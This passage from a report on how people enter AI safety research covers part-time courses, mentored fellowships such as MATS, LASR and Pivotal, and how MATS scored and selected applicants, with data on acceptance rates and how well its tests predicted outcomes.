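Bootcamp participants work mostly on problems that someone else has already solved, so a part-time project is a better test of whether they can do research. In SPAR, people work remotely with a mentor alongside a job or degree. *Programs Directory* (2026), a personal guide by a former Anthropic fellow, recommends SPAR to people who can code a little and want a first real project, and puts the workload at 5 to 40 hours a week. Part-time remote programmes accept nearly 20% of applicants, compared with 3 to 10% for selective full-time ones, according to a roadmap cited in cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026).

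AI Safety Camp, which began in 2018, is the oldest of the 17 programmes that Thomas-Walters examined. Participants apply to join a small online team working on a project that its leader has proposed. The camp runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year. It was the only one of the programmes to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. The assessors warned that the camp draws people who are already interested in AI safety, so those who later became researchers might have done so without it.

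Apart Research's hackathons require the least time. Small teams choose a question, build or test something over a weekend and submit a short report. Apart held a hackathon on groups of AI agents on 6–8 November 2026. A weekend is too short for careful research, but long enough for people to find out whether they enjoy the work and to produce something they can show a mentor.

Some programmes, such as TARA, a 14-week part-time technical programme, cater to people who can't relocate. *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline*, by TARA's organisers, argues that full-time fellowships abroad shut out many skilled engineers with jobs or families.

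### Why a course is also a filter

Anyone can read BlueDot's course materials online without applying. BlueDot tells applicants that they are applying for access to its community, and it also offers advice and grants for people changing career. It turns away half the applicants, which suggests that the courses are meant to provide more than the reading.

Course organisers can judge how serious people are by how carefully they apply, whether they keep attending and whether they come prepared. After ten hours of discussion, a facilitator also knows things about a participant that a CV leaves out. BlueDot has worked with recruiters at other organisations to find promising candidates among its former participants. In *Running versions of our courses* (2026), it also asks people who run their own copies of its courses to report any "standout participants".

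It is less clear how well the filter works. In *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)*, BlueDot found that its application decisions broadly agreed with facilitators' later views of which participants were strong. But it called its measures of a strong participant, which included missing no more than one session, "highly lossy proxies for impact". *Programs Directory* claims that a BlueDot certificate measurably helps with later applications, but gives no measurement.

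These programmes also help participants find out whether AI safety suits them. At ARENA, participants' average confidence that it was a good fit rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10. One of the 26 left planning to work in a neighbouring field, which is also useful if it saves that person years in the wrong job.

People rejected from a course can still study its material. Someone who didn't get into BlueDot's *AGI Strategy* course, and who had hosted a day of an Apart hackathon in London, set up *Reading group for BlueDot AGI Strategy curriculum*. Its members can read and debate the same texts, but they don't get the introductions and recommendations that BlueDot can give its participants.

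### One syllabus for thousands of people

BlueDot's and ARENA's materials reach many people who never take their courses. By the end of 2023, BlueDot estimated that more than 100 local groups were using its curricula. CAMBRIA, a three-week bootcamp in New York, bases its teaching on ARENA's, according to the listings site *Applied Cognitive Oversight Tracker*.

A common syllabus gives newcomers the same vocabulary before their first project, so a mentor doesn't have to explain what scalable oversight is. It also lets a small group without an expert teach a decent course. New research can reach students quickly, since one revision updates the course for everybody who uses it.

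The drawback of a shared curriculum is that everyone misses the same topics. If a hundred groups each wrote their own reading list, a problem that one list left out would probably appear on another. BlueDot sends people mainly interested in biased hiring tools or fairness to other courses, so its participants meet something closer to the narrow version of AI safety that Harding and Kirk-Giannini criticise. McDougall says that three of the five exercise sets in ARENA's new alignment chapter draw directly on Anthropic's research blog. There may be a good reason for this, as Anthropic publishes a lot of work that suits exercises, but it still means that many future researchers will practise by repeating one company's experiments.

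Introductory training can change what someone works on. In *Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, a software engineer who had already read about the subject writes that the unit on mechanistic interpretability changed the direction of their work. At ARENA, 18 of 26 participants said their career goals had shifted at least partly during the programme. Neither example shows that participants are converging on the same topics, since they may have changed direction in different ways.

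Teachers can reduce the risk by including critics, as MAIA does, or by having participants investigate different threats and compare them, as BlueDot does. The syllabus may also matter less for people who go on to a fellowship, where the choice of mentor largely determines what they work on.

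## Research fellowships with a mentor

Most research fellowships are full-time and last about three months. Programmes pay fellows, provide an office and usually cover travel. Each fellow needs a mentor's attention every week, so fellowships take far fewer people than courses do. Even so, cleverhack calls mentored programmes the most common route into a research job from outside the field. The largest, MATS, reported having 631 alumni by August 2026. That is slightly more than the number of technical staff McAleese counted in the whole field in 2025, although some alumni now work on other things.

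### How MATS grew

MATS began in late 2021 as a trial with a single mentor, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) wanted more people to work on alignment theory, meaning reasoning about alignment from first principles instead of running experiments. It asked facilitators of the Cambridge reading course that later became BlueDot's to suggest promising participants. After interviews, it paid those it selected to work 10 hours a week for six weeks. Each picked an existing piece of research from Hubinger's selection and wrote a post that explained and extended it. Hubinger used the posts to decide who could join a two-month programme to work on problems from his list.

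MATS's first full-scale programme had 31 fellows and seven mentors (MATS, *Summer 2022*). Fellows spent five weeks online and then eight in Berkeley. The programme had 58 fellows and 17 mentors the following winter (MATS, *Winter 2023*), and 98 fellows and 57 mentors in summer 2025 (MATS, *Summer 2025*). MATS planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026.

The number of mentors has therefore grown much faster than the number of fellows. There were more than four fellows per mentor in summer 2022, and the 2026 plan had 1.2. Some mentors share a fellow, while others take several. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, has supervised about 60 MATS fellows. But fellows now have many more people and topics to choose from than when everybody worked from one researcher's list.

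In 2026 MATS also added an autumn programme, which it described as part of a move to three fellowships a year. The first autumn cohort ran for ten weeks and finished on 4 December. If all three cohorts were as large as the one planned for summer 2026, MATS would train 360 people a year, about a third of McAleese's total for the field.

Theory is now only one of seven tracks at MATS. The others are empirical research, forecasting and strategy, policy, computer security, biosecurity, and founding organisations. The programme has changed what its initials stand for to match, from "ML Alignment Theory Scholars" (ML is machine learning) to "Machine Alignment Transparency and Security".

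### What a MATS fellow does

Each track contains several streams, and each stream has its own research agenda and one or more mentors. Mentors rank the applicants they would like to work with, and applicants rank the streams. MATS uses both sets of rankings to match applicants with streams and sends each successful applicant a single offer, according to its *Frequently asked questions*. Fellows therefore already have a mentor when they start, much as doctoral students have a supervisor.

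Most MATS fellows go to Berkeley and the rest mainly to London. In the winter 2027 programme, which starts in January, they will work 40 hours a week for 12 weeks and receive $1,600 a week, or $19,200 in total. MATS also pays for travel, housing, and weekday lunches and dinners. Technical fellows can spend up to $16,000 a month on compute, and others up to $8,000. Between summer 2026 and summer 2027, the stipend on offer rises from $15,000 to $19,200, and the compute budget for the whole programme rises from $12,000 to $24,000.

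Fellows' say over their projects depends on the stream. In the "megastream", shared by a large group of mentors, the programme starts with a session where dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and other organisations pitch projects. Fellows have about a week to try some of these before submitting their preferences. In the second week they start on an assigned project, and whoever pitched it becomes their main mentor.

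Another stream, which builds tests of AI systems' ability to defend computer networks, assigns the direction and lets fellows decide how to pursue it. A more philosophical stream, on when people can justifiably trust AI systems, expects mentor and fellow to agree on a topic by the second week. At the Alignment Research Center, most fellows work on several projects, and they typically spend about a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work.

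MATS tells fellows to expect at least an hour a week with their mentor, plus messages in between. At the Alignment Research Center, two or three hours a week is common. The stream on trust adds a two-hour group meeting to the individual hour. Arthur Conmy, a mentor, holds a weekly hour for his whole group and meets fellows separately as needed.

With an hour a week, mentors often have time to discuss only the technical side of a project, according to MATS Research. MATS therefore gives every fellow a research manager, a staff member who meets most fellows and mentors weekly. The manager follows the project's progress, comments on plans and helps when work stalls. MATS says managers may also advise on careers, job applications and where to publish. The role grew out of a support team that MATS introduced in winter 2022–23.

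About halfway through, fellows submit a research plan, which must set out a threat model (how AI could cause the harm they are worried about), a theory of change (how their research would help prevent it) and what they will produce. At the end they present their work to other researchers at a symposium. In summer 2025, ten fellows gave talks and every fellow showed a poster.

Fellows share housing, meals and an office, and attend seminars and short talks by other fellows. MATS reports that, according to its alumni, the connections they made with peers had the largest effect on them years later.

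After the symposium, fellows can apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months, with $7,680 a month for living costs and housing, and further money for compute. MATS decides using the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's plan and final presentation. It accepts about 80% of applicants, and about 75% of all fellows continue, which implies that nearly all fellows apply. A fellow who takes the shortest extension spends around nine months at MATS in total. MATS estimates that extensions account for roughly 60% of the time that fellows spend in the programme.

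### Compared with a doctorate

Fellowships and doctorates are both apprenticeships. The newcomer usually works on a senior researcher's agenda, takes on a question the senior researcher considers manageable, and learns by trying to answer it.

The largest difference from a doctorate is how long the mentoring lasts. A fellow who gets the minimum hour a week spends 12 hours with a mentor in the main programme, or about 38 hours if the meetings continue through a six-month extension. A doctoral student who sees a supervisor for an hour a week, 45 weeks a year, gets 180 hours over four years. The student also has time to choose a hard question, fail and start again, whereas a fellow who spends four weeks on an idea that doesn't work has used a third of the main programme.

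On the other hand, a fellow is less likely than a doctoral student to lose direction. A research manager asks about progress every week, the plan is due halfway through, and strangers will see the results within three months. Doctoral students can go much longer without showing their work to anyone but their supervisor.

The two routes also give access to different people. Many MATS mentors work at AI companies, non-profits or government institutes, which don't award doctorates. A student who wants to learn from them would normally need a job or an internship there. But fellows leave without a degree, which matters more to anyone who wants to become a professor than to AI safety employers, to whom it may matter little because they rely more on recommendations from people they trust.

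### Other fellowships

Fellows at LASR Labs in London spend an introductory week studying and criticising a handful of possible projects, then say which they prefer. LASR forms teams of three or four, each with a supervisor, and every team spends the next 12 weeks writing and submitting a paper. LASR includes the first week because two equally well-executed projects can differ enormously in how much they matter. The week gives fellows practice in research taste, which the employers Teichman describes found so hard to hire for, though LASR acknowledges that learning to judge projects often takes many years.

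Pivotal, also in London, is more like a smaller MATS. According to Pivotal, fellows in a cohort of about 25 meet weekly with a mentor and a research manager. Most produce a paper or report of 10 to 20 pages. Pivotal says that about 70% of the fellows in a recent cohort went on to funded extensions of up to six months.

At the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), fellows have more freedom to choose a topic. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* gives them two weeks to explore the subject before they settle on a proposal with their supervisor. They might write a report, a journal article or a newspaper opinion piece. GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026) reports that some fellows in that cohort extended earlier work while others took up something new. GovAI also runs an applied track in London for projects other than research, one of the few programmes that address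 Clay's complaint that fellowships train only researchers. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* describes a separate three-month fellowship in Washington.

The table gives the terms for recent or upcoming cohorts. The figures for MATS, LASR Labs, Pivotal and GovAI come from the programmes' own announcements. Those for ERA and Astra come from cleverhack's November 2026 map, which is less reliable because it still listed MATS's old stipend of $1,250 a week. Dashes mark unconfirmed details.

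| Programme | Length | Place | Stipend | Compute | Team or individual | Field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks | Berkeley, London | $19,200 | Up to $16,000 a month | Mostly individual | Technical and governance |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | London | £15,000 | No figure given | Teams of 3–4 | Technical |
| Pivotal | 9 weeks | London | £6,000, or £8,000 for senior fellows | £2,500 or more | Either | Technical and governance |
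| ERA | 10 weeks | Cambridge | Paid, amount not listed | Research expenses | – | Technical and governance |
| Astra | 5 months | Berkeley | $8,400 a month | – | – | Broad, including founders |
| GovAI (research track) | 3 months | London | £12,000 | No figure given | Individual | Governance |

Iliad, which works on the mathematics of alignment, also runs a fellowship, with cohorts starting in January and February 2027.

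The stipends aren't directly comparable because some programmes also help with housing. LASR pays about £1,150 a week, GovAI £1,000 and Pivotal £670 for an ordinary fellow, but Pivotal adds £2,000 towards housing for people who don't already live in London, and MATS provides free housing. Stipends can also change a lot from one cohort to the next. LASR's rose by more than a third in a single round, from the £11,000 it offered for its summer 2026 programme (Nawab, 2026, *Apply to LASR Labs by March 30th!*).

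### Speed, access and papers

Fellowships suit a field whose researchers think very capable AI systems could arrive within a few years. If they are right, someone who starts a doctorate now may finish too late to affect how companies build those systems, whereas a fellow can be working on a current problem within weeks.

Fellowships also make good use of scarce supervisors, who may need to spare only an hour a week. Programme staff do the rest, including finding applicants, housing fellows and noticing when a project has stalled. If a fellow turns out to be unsuited to research, the fellow and mentor find out early, before committing to years of work together.

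Fellows can also leave with a paper to show employers. LASR requires every team to submit one, and three of these papers got into the main programme of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2025. MATS counts more than 215 publications, or about one for every three alumni. That ratio is a poor guide to a typical fellow's chances of publishing, since several fellows may share a paper, one fellow may write many, and recent cohorts have had little time to publish.

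A paper often takes longer than the main programme. MATS says that fellows in the megastream frequently receive funding and mentorship afterwards to finish their projects, and that this usually leads to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author. These fellows may take nine months or more to produce a paper.

Fellows rate these programmes highly. MATS fellows gave a recent programme an average of 9.4 out of 10, and Pivotal's fellows rated its quality at 8.8. Pivotal warns that such scores are easy to game and don't measure research impact. Fellows would probably give high marks even if they had learned little, because they have just had a sought-after place, a stipend and three months among like-minded colleagues.

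### Short projects

The main worry about this format is that it favours questions with quick answers. Suppose a fellow could either test a known method on a new model, which should produce a result in eight weeks, or try to find out why the method sometimes fails, which might take a year and produce no answer. With a plan due in week six and a presentation in week twelve, the test is the safer choice, even if the other question matters more. The fellow also needs the mentor's endorsement for an extension, which is another reason to avoid a project that might waste the mentor's time.

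A fellow's short project can contribute to a long agenda that the mentor keeps going for years, with each fellow adding a result. This is a reasonable way to make progress, but it gives fellows more practice in carrying out research than in deciding what to research. It does more to meet the demand for iterators than to prepare people to be connectors.

Some MATS fellows have started new research agendas. MATS's *One program, three ways to contribute* lists several that took shape there, including developmental interpretability, the study of how a network's internal structure forms during training. Jesse Hoogland, a fellow in winter 2022–23, developed that agenda and founded an organisation, Timaeus, to pursue it. A few successes among more than 600 alumni show that fellowships can produce more than small, safe projects, but they don't show how many other fellows dropped an ambitious idea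 because it wouldn't fit the fellowship.

Extensions also help, but fellows have to choose a project before they know whether they will get an extension. A fellow who is confident of getting one could plan for nine months from the start, which may be sensible given that 80% of applicants succeed.

### The MATS Residency

MATS has also created a much longer programme, the MATS Residency, which it announced in August 2026. MATS's *A home for long-horizon AI safety research that reduces catastrophic risk* says that the field's foundational problems "take years, not weeks". The residency pays researchers $155,000 to $285,000 a year to pursue their own agenda for 6 to 24 months. Even the lowest salary is nearly twice a fellow's annualised stipend, although fellows also get free housing. Residents can work in Berkeley, London or Washington and must be there in person at least a third of the time.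 MATS sets no fixed limit on their compute.

Residents choose one of three tracks. Bridge is for experienced people from neighbouring fields and for AI safety researchers who need more time to establish themselves. It includes help finding a job. Anchor offers engineers and other researchers up to two years as staff researchers, as an alternative to a doctorate or a first postdoctoral job. Incubation is for people founding an organisation or a new research agenda.

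Residents have advisers instead of a mentor. The advisers comment at set points and don't supervise day to day. According to MATS's *A program built around impact, held to a consistent standard*, residents work in blocks, typically of 12 weeks. At the end of each block, they give a review panel evidence of what they have done and their aims for the next block. MATS says residents should feel free to take risks, but the advisers may also recommend whether to continue a resident's support. A resident with a two-year plan may therefore feel pressure to have something to show every 12 weeks, the length of an ordinary fellowship.

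The Residency will take at most 30 people a year, a quarter of the number MATS planned for in summer 2026 alone. Applicants are also expected to have a substantial body of previous work, which most people finishing a first fellowship lack. The first residents start in early 2027, so there are no results yet.

### One contract after another

Fellowships are short, and some people do several. Pivotal lists MATS among the places its alumni go next. Naci Cankaya did research under mentors at SPAR and then at MATS before joining MIRI, according to MATS's *Naci Cankaya*.

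Someone who did Pivotal with a six-month extension, then MATS with a twelve-month extension, would spend almost two years in training. They would have to be accepted four times, twice for admission and twice for an extension, and might spend part of each stay applying for whatever came next. A doctoral student also faces reviews, but normally has one supervisor and one institution throughout.

This may not happen often, since the analysis of former fellows found few direct moves between programmes. Moving can also be useful, because a second mentor exposes a fellow to a different agenda and gives employers another opinion of the fellow's work.

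Further training is harder to defend when the person is already good enough for a job. MATS says the Bridge track may suit alumni who can't yet join a leading AI company because of visa delays, hiring schedules or a team's limited capacity. Six more months of paid research is much better for them than unemployment, but they lack a job, and more training won't create one. MATS describes the Anchor track as a long-term home for researchers, but it lasts two years at most, less time than a doctorate usually takes.

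### Moving to a few cities

Nearly all these programmes take place in Berkeley, London, Cambridge or Washington. This makes sense because many mentors already work in those cities, and fellows who share an office can help each other every day. If alumni are right that they benefited most from meeting their peers, a fellow working alone at home would miss much of the benefit.

Free travel and housing make the move affordable, but they don't help much if a fellow has a child at school or a partner who can't leave a job. MATS allows remote work in some cases, depending mainly on the mentor, and occasionally lets exceptionally strong candidates work 20 hours a week. Fellows who need a J-1 visa to work in the United States can't work part-time.

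MATS arranges J-1 visas for fellows going to Berkeley. If someone has trouble getting one, MATS can probably offer a place in its London office instead, but it provides no visa support there, so this mainly helps people who already have the right to work in Britain. LASR and GovAI help their fellows with British visas. About half of MATS fellows are international, so many people manage to move, but that figure doesn't include people who didn't apply because of the location.

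## How fellows are chosen

Most full-time fellowships turn away more than nine out of ten applicants. According to Kidd, MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, when it first held open applications, and 4.3% in summer 2025. In an earlier, undated comment, Kidd put the rate at about 15%. Pivotal typically accepts about 3% and estimates that similar programmes accept between 1% and 5%.

The acceptance rate at MATS fell from 33% in 2022 to 4.3% in 2025 because applications grew much faster than places. The number of fellows roughly tripled, from 31 to 98, while the number of applicants, estimated from these rates, grew about 24-fold, from roughly 95 to about 2,300.

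### What the rates measure

The 4.3% acceptance rate is out of everyone who submitted the first form. Many of them never finished the later stages, and MATS accepted about 7% of those who did.

The figures for 2026 come from a less certain source, *MATS fellow selection* (2026), a set of 31 analyses dated 10 May. It is unsigned but apparently internal to MATS, because it draws on applicants' records and mentors' ratings. A language model seems to have written part of it, since it includes notes about software bugs fixed and facts saved to "project memory". MATS doesn't seem to have commented on it publicly.

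Some of its numbers agree with what MATS staff have said elsewhere. One of the analyses, *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, counts 1,454 completed applications for summer 2025, and 98 fellows out of 1,454 is 6.7%, close to Kidd's 7%. The commentary is less reliable than the tables. In the same analysis, the text says the share of applicants whose highest degree is a bachelor's has grown, but the table shows a fall from 44% to 35%.

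For summer 2026, MATS reports about 120 offers to 2,200 applicants, or 5.4%. That is a rise from 4.3% if the 2,200 includes everyone who submitted the first form, but a fall from 6.7% if it includes only those who completed every stage. The first interpretation seems more likely, because MATS screened people out after the first form in 2026, so many applicants could not have completed every stage. An organiser at another fellowship guessed that acceptance rates across the field had stayed about the same for two years, because programmes had added places as interest grew.

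### The odds of getting in somewhere

An acceptance rate is the share of applicants who get into one programme, and many people apply to several. Suppose 1,000 people all apply to the same five fellowships, each with 40 places. Each fellowship accepts 4% of its applicants, but together they have 200 places, so 20% of the applicants become fellows if every place is filled.

In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) describes spending about 60 hours applying to seven programmes. MATS took 22 of those hours and ended in a rejection. SPAR, Astra and ERA accepted yeedrag, who had heard that ERA makes offers to only about 1% of applicants. The SPAR offer depended partly on luck, because SPAR had first sent a rejection that turned out to be a misunderstanding, and this was discovered only because two mentors got in touch.

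Getting three offers isn't typical. In the example above, the average chance is 20%, but the strongest applicants might get several offers while others have almost no chance anywhere. An applicant's odds depend on how they compare with the others, which they usually can't know.

Part-time programmes let people apply for several projects at once. SPAR's *Advice for applying* reports an autumn 2025 acceptance rate of 13% for people who applied to one or two projects and 33% for those who applied to six or more. Some of this difference may arise because keener or more flexible people send more applications. The most popular project received 249 applications and the least popular received five.

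SPAR has since become harder to get into. Kairos (2026), which runs the programme, reports that applications rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months and that it expected to accept well over 500 people. If each application came from a different person, the acceptance rate would be around 9%, compared with the 18% that yeedrag reported for autumn 2025. Kairos thinks many of the extra applications were weak, so a strong applicant's chances probably fell by less than the overall rate.

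Applicants can also reapply. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that about a quarter of MATS's summer 2026 applicants had applied before. Mentors listed 15% of them as people they wanted, compared with 6% of first-time applicants. Practice may have helped, but people who came close the first time are also more likely to reapply.

### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

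Until recently each stream at MATS reviewed its own applicants. Summer 2026 was the first cohort for which MATS reviewed everyone centrally before mentors saw them, in three stages:

1. Applicants described their background, experience and motivation, and picked one or more tracks. A language model screened out those who clearly fell below a minimum standard and suggested suitable streams for the rest.
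2. Language models marked the remaining applications against written criteria. About 600 people with the highest scores went through.
3. Applicants chose particular streams. Mentors reviewed them, often with an interview or a work test, and ranked the ones they wanted.

MATS then made its offers and put about 63 more people on a waiting list.

For the winter 2027 cohort, MATS added a 20-minute reasoning test to the first form. Applicants to the empirical track, which covers experimental work on AI systems, then took one or two tests of research taste and technical skill before they could choose a stream. The coding assessment took three to five hours.

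About three-quarters of the summer 2026 applicants chose the empirical track. MATS combined their marks into one score:

- **Score** = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills
- **Technical execution** = 0.50 × machine learning + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Relevance depends on how closely the applicant's experience matches the streams they are interested in. It is 1.0 for direct experience, 0.85 for adjacent experience and 0.60 for distant experience.

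Suppose an applicant scores 8 for research skills, 7 for machine learning, 6 for software, 9 for mathematics and 7 for soft skills. (These marks are out of 10 for simplicity; MATS's real scores ran from 0 to 4.) Technical execution comes to 0.50 × 7 + 0.30 × 6 + 0.20 × 9 = 7.1. With direct experience, the applicant's overall score is 0.50 × 8 + 0.35 × 7.1 + 0.15 × 7, or about 7.5. With distant experience, the research mark falls from 8 to 4.8 and the overall score to 5.9. A 10 for research would raise that overall score only to 6.5.

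### Does the score predict whom mentors want?

The analyses use a statistic called AUC (area under the curve) to measure how well a score predicts which applicants mentors ranked. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen applicant whom mentors ranked had a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom they didn't. A score that predicts no better than a coin toss has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

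*Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* reports an AUC of 0.82 for all empirical applicants. This figure is inflated because MATS had used the score to decide which applicants mentors saw, and mentors could rank only those applicants. Among the applicants mentors saw, the AUC was 0.68. The score therefore somewhat predicts whom mentors will want, but they often preferred a lower-scoring applicant.

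The exact weights don't seem to matter much. MATS chose them by judgement, and *Are the composite weights right?* tested them by looking for the weights that best predicted mentors' rankings. The best-fitting weights gave 57% to research, 23% to mathematics and nothing to machine learning, perhaps because machine learning skill overlaps with the others. They raised the AUC only from 0.67 to 0.71, a difference within the margin of error. Giving all five marks equal weight did as well as MATS's formula.

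The same analysis found the relevance multipliers close to ideal, but this only means that mentors also preferred applicants with closely related experience. It can't show whether those applicants do better research, or what the field loses by preferring them.

A single score is also a compromise between mentors who want different things. According to *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* (10.0 is the summer 2026 cohort), mentors in interpretability streams gave the most weight to mathematics and research skills. Mentors in streams on oversight and on controlling untrusted models cared more about software engineering and soft skills.

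### The coding test

Before 2026, MATS used a standard coding test from the company CodeSignal. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* compares applicants' test results with whether they got in and, for those who did, with their mentors' later ratings.

For the ratings, it uses a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1. The correlation is +1 if ranking the fellows by test result gives the same order as ranking them by rating, −1 if it gives the reverse order, and 0 if the test results don't help predict the ratings.

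| Cohort | AUC for admission | Correlation with mentors' ratings | Fellows compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025 | 0.71 | −0.11 | 57 |
| Summer 2025 | 0.70 | −0.18 | 70 |
| Winter 2026 | 0.78 | +0.02 | 71 |

People who did well on the test were more likely to get in, as expected, since MATS used it in selection. Among those admitted, mentors rated high scorers no higher than other fellows. With so few fellows, each correlation between test scores and mentor ratings could be off by about 0.25 in either direction, but three cohorts showed no clear positive result, so a strong relationship among fellows is unlikely.

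There could still be a strong relationship among applicants, because fellows who are weak at coding got in by being good at something else. Suppose success depends equally on coding and research ability, and MATS admits anyone who scores at least 14 out of 20 across the two. One fellow gets in with 10 for coding and 4 for research, and another with 5 and 9. They do equally well, so coding seems irrelevant. But an applicant with 5 for coding and 4 for research would have done worse than either, and nobody sees this because MATS turned that applicant away.

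Fellows' scores may also be too similar for the comparison to be informative. yeedrag had heard that the average MATS applicant scored about 540 out of 600. If nearly all fellows score between 500 and 600, the comparison can't show how someone who scored 300 would have done.

This is enough reason not to choose between two strong applicants by their coding results, but it doesn't show that MATS could admit people who can't code. To find out whether it could, MATS would have to admit some applicants regardless of their test results, or follow the careers of people it rejected.

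The same problem affects a comparison of MATS's score with an outside test. Applicants to the megastream spent five hours on a research engineering exercise that MATS hadn't designed. In *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, MATS's score correlated at just 0.05 with the results of the 87 people who finished. The paper acknowledges that all 87 had already come through several rounds of selection.

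Longer tests that resemble research may tell mentors more. Astra gave one applicant, yeedrag, five hours to form hypotheses about a topic, run experiments and prepare a 30-minute presentation. One MATS stream has asked for about 12 hours of research. But if 300 people each spend 12 hours on a test, they spend 3,600 hours in total, almost two years of full-time work, and most of them won't get a place. In 2026 MATS tried a shorter test of research taste. *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports that the test slightly improved predictions of mentors' rankings, but the improvement could have been chance.

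### How much an application reveals

*What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* used everything MATS had recorded at application, including education, coding results and reviewers' marks, to predict mentors' ratings of fellows. If these features explained 100% of the variance in ratings, MATS could work out each fellow's rating exactly from the application, while at 0% they would predict no better than guessing the average for everyone.

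The features explained 8% of the variance in winter 2025, 34% in summer 2025 and 26% in winter 2026. The text summarises this as less than 25%, which is wrong for two of the three cohorts in its table.

Even so, the larger figures probably overstate how well an application predicts the ratings. In the two later cohorts, the analysis fitted at least seven features to fewer than 70 fellows. In groups that small, seven features unrelated to the ratings would explain 10 to 13% of the variance by chance. *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* found that reviewers' assessment of an applicant's publications was the most consistent predictor.

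The ratings are not a very good measure of success either. Mentors rated fellows on technical skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to its aims. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* found that a single overall impression accounted for 60 to 69% of the variation in these ratings, so a mentor who liked a fellow's research tended to give high marks for everything. In *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, mentors' ratings barely agreed with MATS's own reviews of fellows' research, and the agreement weakened over time. Applications can't predict ratings well if the ratings depend heavily on who gives them.

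MATS can therefore be fairly confident in rejecting applicants at the bottom of the list, but not in choosing number 120 over number 121. Many applicants who narrowly miss a place are probably about as good as the last ones accepted.

### References

MATS tells applicants that strong, specific references from known researchers, professors or other reputable professionals count for a lot. MATS's *Winter 2026* explains that referees fill in a form with MATS's own questions instead of writing letters, which makes their answers easier to compare.

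*Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* found that in summer 2026 mentors ranked 19.6% of applicants who had a referee at an AI safety organisation and 7.2% of those who didn't. The gap was smaller for referees from academic AI research, at 11.3% against 7.1%. Applicants with a referee from an industry other than AI did worse than those without one.

Mentors may trust referees they know, as employers do. But applicants with such a referee have usually worked in the field already, and may be better prepared. *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* gives some support to the second explanation. In the winter 2026 cohort, fellows with a referee at an AI safety organisation got slightly higher ratings, averaging 7.65 against 7.31 for the others. But after accounting for reviewers' marks, knowing where the referee worked didn't improve the prediction of those ratings. This is weak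 evidence, because the comparison covers only 59 fellows and no rejected applicants.

Applicants who have never worked with an AI safety researcher are at a disadvantage. MATS suggests they first join SPAR or a similar programme, which would give them experience and a referee. This is one reason people do several programmes in a row.

Programmes have also started to share what they know about applicants. yeedrag's coding result and references from MATS also counted towards the application to Astra. Kairos is testing a database called Talent Commons, where organisations can share information about applicants and participants. People can see their own profiles, add to them or opt out. Kairos hopes it will lead to shared application forms, which would save applicants a lot of time. But when programmes share information, a poor result or a lukewarm reference could count against someone at five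 programmes instead of one, so applying to several would improve their chances less than it does now.

### Are fellowships choosing people who are good at applying?

In the comments on Kidd's post about founders, where Kidd and a critic argued over whether MATS fellows were getting worse, Kidd also mentioned the falling acceptance rate. The critic replied that a falling rate would itself cause the problem. When one applicant in three gets in, most can just describe themselves honestly, but at one in 20 they have much more reason to practise the coding test, hurry out a paper and learn which risks MATS takes seriously. If enough of them do, selection will favour people who are good at applying. This is Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure becomes less useful once people aim at it.

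Some parts of an application are much easier to fake than others. A reference from someone who supervised the applicant for six months is hard to fake. But according to *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, MATS in 2026 also marked applicants on how closely their ranking of AI risks matched a reference order. Anyone who found out that order could copy it.

Language models make written answers easier to fake too. MATS bans applicants from using these models unless a test explicitly allows it. *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* describes how MATS also ran the 2026 applications through software that detects AI-written text.

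The better coding results that Kidd cited could also come from practising for the test, so they don't rebut the critic. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* found that mentors' average rating of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 across the four cohorts from summer 2024 to winter 2026. That doesn't fit Kidd's account of steady improvement, though Kidd may have had earlier cohorts in mind, and it doesn't support the critic's account of decline either. Mentors may rate fellows against others in the same cohort, in which case the average would stay flat even if quality changed.

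Kidd disputed the critic's claim about how little fellows understood the risks, but agreed that more mentors now cared mainly about research execution rather than knowledge of AI safety strategy, and welcomed this. If Kidd is right about the mentors, fellows may have changed because MATS is finding the people its mentors ask for, and gamed applications may have little to do with it.

Someone who was a fellow in both the fourth and eighth cohorts (the eighth was in summer 2025) thought the quality of fellows had fallen slightly. In the eighth, they met some people who seemed never to have thought about existential risk, though most were very concerned about it. The eighth also had fewer people who impressed them than the fourth, but fewer who were very incompetent. One reader suggested that early cohorts could have been worse on average and still more valuable, if a few exceptional people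 do most of the important work. Another possible explanation is that people with a long-standing interest in AI safety applied early, leaving fewer of them to apply later.

The former fellow suggested asking applicants questions such as why training might lead an AI system to seek power, and having them answer without the internet or a language model. ERA already does something similar. After a round of recorded video answers, it gave yeedrag an hour-long interview that required a solid understanding of AI safety and existential risk.

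Others doubted this would help. One person argued that researchers can do excellent safety work, such as building software tools for other researchers, without believing that AI threatens humanity. Those on the former fellow's side replied that a fellowship cannot control what people do afterwards, so it should choose people who will still care about safety when a company offers them a better-paid job on something else.

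The doubter was partly persuaded. Mentors naturally want whoever will get the current project done, and may think little about what that person will do in ten years. MATS could correct for this by weighing applicants' long-term aims more heavily, and it has enough applicants to do so without giving up much technical skill. But the doubter still wanted a better test than the proposed questions, because applicants could easily learn the answers.

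## Doctorates, postdocs and faculty posts

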